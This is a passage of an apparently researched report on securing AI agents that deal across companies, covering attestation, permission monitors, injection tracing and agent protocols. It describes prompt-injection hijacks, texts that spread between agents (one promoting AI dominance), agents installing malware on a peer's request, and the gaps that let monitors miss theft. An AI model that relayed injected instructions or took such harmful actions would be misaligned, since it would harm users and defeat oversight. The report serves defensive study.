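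The delays are identical because the researchers started each attack halfway through the timer's one-second interval, half a second before the next bundle was due. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor at the default setting, so shorter intervals are practical.

In a separate simulated test, AEGIS caught all four attacks. Network leak detection, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two, and analysis of each agent's behaviour in isolation caught none. AEGIS also raised no alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but with a sample that small, its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

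Rules about permitted behaviour caught three of the four attacks. AEGIS caught the fourth, the compromised tool, only with an optional layer that looks for known injection patterns. A reduced version that checked only file paths caught none.

### Evidence from four home-made attacks

Li and colleagues built the attacks, the rules and their own versions of the rival defences. The test therefore shows that the prototype's parts work together, that AEGIS notices when an agent breaks a written rule, and that comparing agents can reveal something that watching each one separately misses.

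These results are weak evidence of what share of real attacks AEGIS would catch. The difference between 75% and 100% is a single attack, and the layer that caught it depends on patterns that an attacker can avoid by rewording. The component test also paired each attack with the check meant to catch it, so removing any one of the four checks gave 75%.

The small amounts of stolen data may not mean that AEGIS stopped the attacks early. In the simulated test, where all four attacks succeeded in getting data out, the first three sent 68, 50 and 519 bytes in total. Exactly the same amounts left before detection in the live test, which suggests that the attacks had finished by the time AEGIS noticed them. A connection of 100 megabits a second can carry about 6 megabytes in half a second, far more than a delivery schedule needs. Detection within a second would help against an attacker copying a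 huge dataset, but it would come too late for the buyer.

### Harm within the rules

AEGIS might not have detected the theft. The system calls would show only that the seller's agent opened a customer file and connected to its usual mail server, as it does for every quotation. If that connection was encrypted, the monitor couldn't read the recipient's address. A record of the tool call would include the address, so it would be the better record to check for this agent.

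Even a complete record can't always distinguish a legitimate request from an attack. Suppose a customer's employee asks the agent to send a quotation to a new colleague, and on another day an attacker who controls the employee's mailbox sends an identical request. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that any policy must treat the two requests alike if the available evidence is the same. If the agent complies with probability *p*, it wrongly refuses the employee with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly obeys the attacker with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A better signature on the same evidence wouldn't help, but a phone call to the customer would, because it adds evidence.

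The stranger's email was an easier case, since a rule allowing each customer's documents to go only to that customer would have exposed it. But somebody has to write that rule, and language models are unreliable at this. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) had models choose permissions for 100 office tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of them and withheld a necessary one in 11%. A smaller model trained for the job made the same errors in 23% and 21%, respectively. Noyan also warns that an attacker who can influence the task description can get extra permissions granted.

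Inferred permissions can still be much better than none. In Noyan's risk-weighted measure, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 28% of the exposure, and adding the trained model removed 84%. (The measure also gives credit for removing permissions that the task needed.)

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked a model to turn 372 written access policies into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results passed every check, compared with 50.3% for a multi-stage process. Some failures concerned only coding style, but others were dangerous, as when the model dropped a condition such as "for their team" and produced a valid rule that let in too many people. An agent that followed such a rule but broke the intended policy would still get a signed verdict of compliant. As with CaMeL's plans,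 the buyer's engineers can't approve the rules in advance if a model writes new ones for each task.

### Tracing a hijack back to its source

A faithful record of the theft would show that the agent called the email tool with the schedule attached, but not that a stranger's message was the reason.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for recovering that reason from the logs. An investigator starts with an action known to be wrong. The software finds the user's request that preceded it and uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the information that prompted it. It then marks the calls that the request didn't justify and traces them back to their origin. If the origin is outside content, such as a web page, the software reports it as the source of the injection.

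The tracing method found the exact point of entry 94% of the time in 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 harmless tool calls. On a smaller sample, the best existing method was right 76% of the time. Tracing can also help repair the damage. In one example, an injection makes an agent register an attacker's access key and then clear its own working memory. An investigator who starts from the cleared memory can find the key and revoke it.

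The method can be used only after somebody notices the theft, and it needs intact logs and the agent's reasoning. When Yao and colleagues linked tool calls by their order in time instead, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. The seller's agent would probably be harder to trace, because much of its legitimate work starts with requests in emails, not with a user's instruction.

Ordinary logs may also record too little for this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites a benchmark by Garcia and colleagues in which every logging framework lost at least 30% of the evidence about what caused what. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds that investigators should consider whether there was an attack, since a model that works as designed can also do harm.

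### The privacy cost of proof

The evidence that would best explain the theft is also what the seller has most reason to withhold. To follow AgentTracer's method, the buyer would need the instructions, reasoning and tool results of the seller's agent, and the tool results include other customers' emails and prices. The buyer would object for the same reason if the seller asked to see the purchasing agent's inputs.

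Sharing hashes instead of text does not always keep the text private. Sokolov notes that anyone who can guess a supplier, an amount or the wording of a permission can test the guess against the hash. With 200 possible suppliers and 100,000 possible amounts, an ordinary computer can try all 20 million combinations in seconds. Mixing a long random value into each hash prevents this, as long as the seller keeps the value secret until it chooses to reveal the record. Observers of Sello's public log can also see which services an agent used, even when the receipts are encrypted.

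The seller could disclose only the records that concern the buyer's schedule, but the buyer would then have to trust that nothing was missing. To help with this, the approved code could keep a separate, numbered chain of records for each customer's documents. The buyer could then ask for the latest number along with a fresh attestation and notice any gap. This works only if the code tracks the schedule's contents when the model summarises or translates them, and if the operator cannot restore an older copy of the chain. An outside auditor could read the rest of the inbox if needed to settle a dispute.

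### The buyer's records

For the schedule, the buyer would want roughly the following:

| Record | When the buyer would see it | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the seller's agent | Before sending the schedule | Refusing an unapproved agent |
| Terms for using the schedule, signed by both sides | Before sending the schedule | Judging later actions |
| Action record for each use of the schedule | Seconds later, if the seller's code sends it automatically | Detecting the theft |
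| Mail provider's receipt | When the seller shares it | Checking the action record |
| The stranger's email and the agent's reasoning | During an investigation | Attribution and repair |

Without the signed terms, an accurate record shows where the schedule went but not whether the seller had agreed to keep it from going there. *AI Identity* (2026) says that when one company's agent delegates work to another's, both companies need consistent records that refer to each other. The buyer's agent could attach a reference number to the schedule and require the seller's recorder to include it in every related entry.

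None of these records would have stopped the stranger from getting the schedule. To do that, the seller's code would have to hold each email until it had checked the proposed action against the terms, which is the job of a permission monitor. A buyer who receives the record promptly could still change its delivery dates or stop sending the seller new documents. Receiving it promptly would help more with a fraudulent order, which the buyer might cancel before anything shipped.

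The records would also help to establish who was to blame, though perhaps not entirely in the buyer's favour. They could show that the seller ran the approved software and that an outsider's email triggered the theft. The seller could reply that the buyer's own engineers had reviewed and accepted that software. That would be a weak defence if the signed terms made the seller responsible for any disclosure. If the terms only required the seller to run the approved agent, the records would show that the seller had complied.

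## Messages between agents that have verified each other

So far only the buyer's agent has asked for proof, but the seller also has reason to ask. It quotes confidential prices and wants to know that an order comes from the manufacturer's purchasing agent. In mutual attestation, each agent proves to the other what software it runs. Even if both checks pass, either agent can still send the other an instruction written by a third party.

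### What mutual attestation proves about the next message

The agents first open an encrypted connection. Each TEE creates a key for it and keeps that key inside the protected area. Each agent then attests to the other as the seller's agent did before, using a signed document that includes a hash of the connection key. Ordinary code on each side checks the other's document and closes the connection if anything is wrong.

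From then on, the buyer's agent can confirm that each message came from the approved sales agent and that nobody altered it on the way. This doesn't show what the sales agent had read before writing the message. Forough and colleagues treat message authenticity and provenance as separate security goals. Authenticity means that a message comes from its claimed sender, while provenance covers where its content came from and what influenced it. Separately attested agents can have authenticity without provenance.

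In the earlier notation, the seller's message depends partly on *z*, the text from outsiders, which attestation does not constrain. The buyer's code has to treat the message as either trusted or untrusted input. If it treats the message as trusted, outsiders' text that was untrusted at the seller becomes trusted at the buyer, although nobody at either company decided to trust those outsiders.

Suppose a stranger's email hijacks the seller's agent, which then tells the buyer's agent to send future payments to a different bank account. The connection is secure and both attestations are valid. The attacker doesn't need access to the connection because the compromised agent relays the instruction through its normal interface, as Chu observes of such attacks.

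Even if a buyer accepts messages only from attested agents, anyone who can write to one of those agents may be able to reach the buyer through it.

### Injected instructions that spread

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an injected instruction could pass directly from one language model to another in a connected system. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a 2025 attack by Cohen and colleagues that spread between email assistants. Each assistant automatically indexed its incoming mail and later retrieved the hostile text while writing outgoing mail.

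The best evidence on newer models comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which studies texts that persuade an agent to adopt a goal or take an action, and then to pass the text on.

In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had hostile instructions from the start. A text promoting the dominance of AI over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Texts with benign goals, such as whale conservation, spread more easily. Agents rarely adopted the text when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to pass it to the rest.

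A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, and the researchers wiped their context windows between meetings, so a text could survive only in an agent's files. All four harmful or unwanted actions the researchers tested spread from agent to agent, including deleting a user's files. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible here as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the text on even when the researchers had put it in the agent's own instructions, and warned the other agent instead.

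Where an agent stored the text made a large difference:

| Where the agent kept the hostile text | Share of infected agents | Meetings in which the text spread |
|---|---|---|
| The file loaded into its system prompt | 88% | 55% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% |

If a text spreads in a fraction *p* of meetings, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. This threshold is about two meetings for the first row and six for the second.

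Attestation could help with the more contagious route. As with the Copilot settings flaw, a fresh attestation that covered the file in the first row would detect the change, as long as the agent never edits that file in its normal work. Blocking the agent's tools from writing to the file would prevent the change.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that a paragraph in the system prompt warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the spread, even when they adapted the texts to get past it. Presenting the other agent's messages as coming from a social network also reduced infection substantially. When the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, their usual methods failed to produce a text that spread. They also found no highly successful spread on the real Moltbook, and they call the risk "real but currently limited".

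That seems a fair assessment of epidemics, but it is less reassuring for the buyer. Instructions to copy a message are conspicuous, and a model can learn to recognise them. The false bank details only have to get from the seller to the buyer, so the message containing them doesn't need to include any unusual request.

### Requests from peers and requests from users

Some models also follow another agent's request after refusing the same request from a person or a document. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents running on 18 different models would install malware. The models, in versions dated from November 2024 to July 2025, included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The command reached the agent in a user's prompt, in a retrieved document, or in a request from a second agent that had read such a document.

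| Source of the command | Models that carried it out at least once |
|---|---|
| User's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The results of Lupinacci and colleagues give only modest support to their conclusion that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Each model faced six versions of the attack, up to three times per version, and failed if any attempt succeeded. Because this test is so lenient to the attacker, nearly every model fails on every route. The difference between users and peers depends on one model, Llama 4, and the comparison with documents depends on three models.

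The agents also had different jobs. The one that received the peer's request existed solely to carry out the other agent's instructions, so it may have complied because that was its job. A fairer test would keep the job and wording the same and change only the stated sender.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examined 1,488 interaction chains in which one agent sought help from another that held sensitive information, and found that risk rose with the level of trust between them. Models may also have a more general bias toward text written by other models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Laurito and colleagues on this preference.

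All the models Lupinacci and colleagues tested are now old, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals in the later experiment show that models don't inevitably defer to their peers. But a model that resists hostile web pages may be less resistant to hostile messages from other agents, so developers have to test for that separately.

### Trust along a chain

Suppose the seller's agent needs a delivery price and passes part of the schedule to a haulage firm's agent. The buyer has approved the seller's software and the seller has approved the haulage firm's, but the buyer might not approve the haulage firm's software. The seller may have checked only that the haulage agent quotes accurately, whereas the buyer cares about how long it keeps the delivery dates and who else can obtain them.

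The buyer could partly solve this by approving only a sales agent whose code requires attestation from the next agent and accepts only programs on a list that the buyer has seen. If the measurement covers the list, and every later agent in the chain has a similar rule, the buyer has good reason to believe that approved software ran at each step. Forough and colleagues list attestation for such chains as an open problem, particularly when the agents run on different kinds of hardware.

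But even a complete solution would show only which programs ran. Write *g*₀ for the user's original instruction and *z*ᵢ for the untrusted content that agent *i* reads. Each agent writes the instruction for the next one:

*g*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ₋₁, *z*ᵢ)

Attesting agent *i* identifies its function *F*ᵢ, so attesting all *n* agents identifies every function in the chain. It doesn't identify the content that went into them, so it can't show that *g*ₙ still serves the purpose of *g*₀. One hijacked agent can redirect everything after it. If each of five agents independently had a 2% chance of being hijacked during a task, the chance of at least one hijack would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

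An instruction can also change without any attacker. In the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, agents often paraphrased the texts they passed on, and the meaning drifted. After several meetings, a text promoting American dominance had turned into remarks about the computing platform the agents ran on. Texts survived best when agents copied them word for word. A user's spending limit or deadline could presumably drift the same way, which is a good reason to send the original wording along with each agent's version.

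*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a case in which a company's agent asks a cloud provider to renew a service. The provider sees an authenticated request, but it can't see what the employee originally asked for, what limits the employee set, or whether retrieved text changed the task.

Li and Xia propose a package of evidence in which each organisation signs its own statements about the authority for an action and what happened, and any conflicts stay visible. They haven't built it, and they stress that a valid signature doesn't make a statement true.

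Agent2Agent (A2A), a widely supported protocol that agents use to find each other and delegate tasks, currently does not pass even the user's identity down a chain of agents. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed its specification in *A2ABreak* and found that each agent learns only who its immediate caller is. If an agent far down the chain needs a password or permission, its request is passed back up the chain and appears to the user to come from the first agent. A dishonest agent in the middle could keep whatever credential the user supplies.

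The proposed remedy is a signed token that names the original user and every agent in the chain. In a formal model of the protocol, A2A's existing protections combined did not prevent the flaw, but adding the token did.

If the token also carried the user's limits, the last agent could check a payee, a maximum price or an expiry date with ordinary code. This would stop a hijacked agent in the middle from raising the price limit, but not from ordering the wrong parts at a permitted price.

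### The NDAI-zone study

Mutual attestation also raises a practical problem, because something has to act on the result. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested what happens when the model has to do this.

The setting was an "NDAI zone", a TEE in which an inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate. The program releases the agreement if they reach a deal; otherwise it releases nothing and deletes the negotiation. An inventor normally holds back details for fear that the investor will take the idea without paying. Inside the zone that fear should disappear, so the inventor's agent ought to disclose everything.

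Earlier results suggested that agents might not behave this way. When Bottazzi and Park gave agents such zones in the negotiation board game Diplomacy, the agents formed fewer and weaker alliances. The researchers suspected that the models couldn't tell whether their surroundings were secure.

In the March 2026 study, an agent selling an invention answered a question from a prospective buyer. The researchers ran each combination of ten models, ten inventions and four kinds of evidence about the surroundings five times, for 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure). The attestations were simulated. No agent ran in a TEE, and a tool reported that the check had passed or failed.

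| What the prompt claimed | What the attestation tool reported | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No TEE | No tool available | 0.303 |
| The agent is in a TEE | No tool available | 0.445 |
| The agent is in a TEE | Pass | 0.468 |
| The agent is in a TEE | Fail | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim raised disclosure by 47%, and a passing attestation added only another 5%. A failed attestation cut disclosure well below the level for agents told they had no TEE.

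The average effect of a pass was small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Disclosure rose for seven models and fell for three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.569 to 0.163. GPT-4o also disclosed about 71% less after a pass than after the bare claim. After a failure, all ten models disclosed less, with reductions ranging from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4.

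Bottazzi and Park summarise each model's response with an index. Let *C* be the change in disclosure caused by the claim alone and *A* the further change caused by a pass. The index is

*A* / (|*C*| + |*A*|)

A value near 1 means the model responded mainly to the attestation, and a value near 0 means it responded mainly to the claim. A negative value means a passing attestation made the model more guarded. Values for the ten models ranged from −0.81 to 0.97, so the models had no typical response to a valid attestation.

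Disclosure is an imperfect measure of whether a model believes it is secure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.250 after a pass, which might reflect caution in negotiation rather than doubt about its security. The failure condition also paired a claim of security with a tool that contradicted it, which could reasonably make a model suspect deceit. The use of a simulated attestation is less of a problem, because a real one could give the model exactly the same text.

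### Ordinary code and the attestation result

The models in this study saw only a report of a proof and could not check the proof itself. An attestation result shown as text is just another input in the context window, so an attacker who can write to that window may be able to imitate a pass. The study suggests that a bare claim works almost as well on average. An attacker who wanted to wreck an honest negotiation could imitate a failure instead.

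Ordinary code should therefore verify the signature, nonce, key and measurement, because the result won't depend on which model the agent uses or what messages the agent has received. The code should also enforce the result. If the buyer's code keeps the delivery schedule out of the model's context window until the seller's attestation passes, the model can't disclose the schedule early, even if it is wrong about its surroundings.

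The best argument for involving the model is that disclosure is often a matter of degree. An inventor's agent has to decide which details to reveal in return for which offer, and nobody can write that judgement as a fixed rule. An agent that doesn't know it is in a protected zone may also hold back so much that the deal fails.

These are good reasons to tell the model the result after the code has checked it, in a part of the prompt that outsiders can't write to, but not to let the model do the check itself. The developer should also tell the model what it may disclose after a pass, and test whether it complies, since the same result led some models to share more and others to share less.

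### Identity, attestation and content in three protocols

A2A handles communication between agents. Google released it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance that June. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries in which agents can look up others they have never dealt with. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical study of the standard.

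| Protocol | Identity | Attestation | Content of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Standard web logins, separately for each connection | No standard field for hardware evidence in an agent's public profile | No check for hostile text |
| AttestMCP | A certificate for each tool server, and authenticated messages | A signed list of what the server may do, without hardware evidence | Labels for origin, and user consent before data moves between servers |
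| ERC-8004 | A transferable blockchain token for each agent | A registry that could record TEE attestations | Not covered, although clients can rate agents |

An A2A agent publishes an "Agent Card", a public file that describes its skills in plain language. Another agent's model reads the card when choosing which agent to contact, so it processes text from an unverified agent before any attestation takes place. Signing the card is optional. A signature proves who published the card, but according to Lotfi and colleagues it doesn't show that the advertised skills are real.

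Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, which belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent, contained an instruction for readers to recommend that agent above others. When used to screen the cards, GPT-5.5 caught 89% of the suspicious and malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught them all but flagged 46% of the benign ones.

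Lotfi and colleagues found eleven flaws in A2A that remain even if everyone follows the specification and switches on every optional safeguard. In one, an authenticated client that knows the identifier of another client's conversation can add messages to it, because the specification doesn't tie a conversation to an owner. Another of the seller's customers could then influence the answers the buyer's agent receives, even though both customers had logged in honestly. The researchers studied the specification, not particular products, so a careful seller may already prevent this.

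Despite its name, AttestMCP doesn't prove what software a server runs. Maloyan and Namiot tested it on 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were injections through content that a server had legitimately retrieved. The success rate for indirect injection alone fell from 47.8% to 18.4%. Maloyan and Namiot don't expect any protocol to eliminate these attacks.

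The largest improvement was against attacks that cross from one server to another, which fell from 61.3% to 8.7%. Users may see a smaller improvement. In a separate comparison, banning all data flow between servers gave the 8.7% rate, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. AttestMCP's default, which is to ask the user each time, left the attack rate at 31.7%. The main test also assumed that users read every consent request carefully.

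ERC-8004 is the most ambitious of the three because it is designed to record how agents have behaved. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a token, its Reputation Registry stores clients' feedback, and its Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, which could include TEE attestations. Xiong and colleagues collected the records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. More than 170,000 agents had registered by then, but the Validation Registry, the part most relevant to attestation, had no confirmed deployment on the main networks.

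| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback once the fakes are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

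The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily open new accounts and rate from those. Most feedback also had no link to a verifiable transaction. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the Reputation Registry can't currently serve as a sign of trustworthiness. Anyone can change the scores for a few cents, which makes them unreliable for a buyer's agent choosing suppliers.

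### Privileges for verified peers

The receiving agent should treat a verified peer's message as untrusted content from a known sender. The seller's agent may have written the message itself, but the ideas in it could have come from anyone who can write to that agent. The buyer's code should therefore treat the message as data that can't add steps to a plan, and any action based on it should go through the permission monitor. If the message contains a fact that would be expensive to get wrong, such as new bank details, the buyer should confirm it through a channel that the seller's agent can't write to.

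There are still good reasons to give a verified peer more privilege than a stranger. Attestation rules out impostors and operators who have swapped the software, so fewer people can attack. The buyer may also have test results for that exact agent and a contract with the company behind it. Some privilege is unavoidable anyway, because the buyer has to send somebody the schedule to get a quotation.

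Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. Systems usually grant permissions when an agent logs in and leave them in place, but the agent's trustworthiness can change with the next thing it reads. A hijacked agent therefore keeps all the access it had before. Extra privilege also makes a peer a more attractive target.

They propose deciding each action separately. In their scheme, *T*_B is the degree of trust in what the agent has read, *T*_I the degree of trust in what it intends to do, and *R* the risk of the action. The system allows the action only if

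(*T*_B × *T*_I) / *R* ≥ *θ*

where *θ* is a safety margin. Intermediate values go to a person for approval. The principle is sensible, and a peer's request for stock levels should clearly need less trust than its request for a payment. But the formula needs numerical values for trust, and a model that estimated them by reading the peer's message could itself be misled.

Shi and colleagues also argue that no program can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions. This is true, but a monitor can still block forbidden actions as they come up, and someone can still prove that a particular design is safe.

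A more practical approach is to give verified peers access to particular resources without giving them authority over the receiving model. The buyer could let an attested seller receive the schedule for one order and submit quotations in a fixed format. It could set each permission according to how much harm a hijacked seller's agent could do with it. A false quotation is tolerable if the buyer's code compares it with other offers and a price limit. But the buyer shouldn't let the seller's agent instruct the buyer's agent as a user would, because the possible harm has no such limit.

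Attestation could justify more privilege if the seller's approved code also labeled its messages with what its model had read. Multi-CaMeL, which separates instructions from data in messages between agents, relies on similar labels within a single system. A buyer would normally have no reason to believe another company's labels. But a hijacked model couldn't change them if ordinary code outside the model attached them and the buyer had approved and attested that code.

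The buyer could then accept a quotation automatically if the seller's model had read only the buyer's request and the official price list, and send it to a person if the model had also read the sales inbox. The labels would have to stay attached to information when the agent stores it in memory and later retrieves it. Otherwise, a note the agent wrote after reading a stranger's email could reappear a week later marked as the seller's own.
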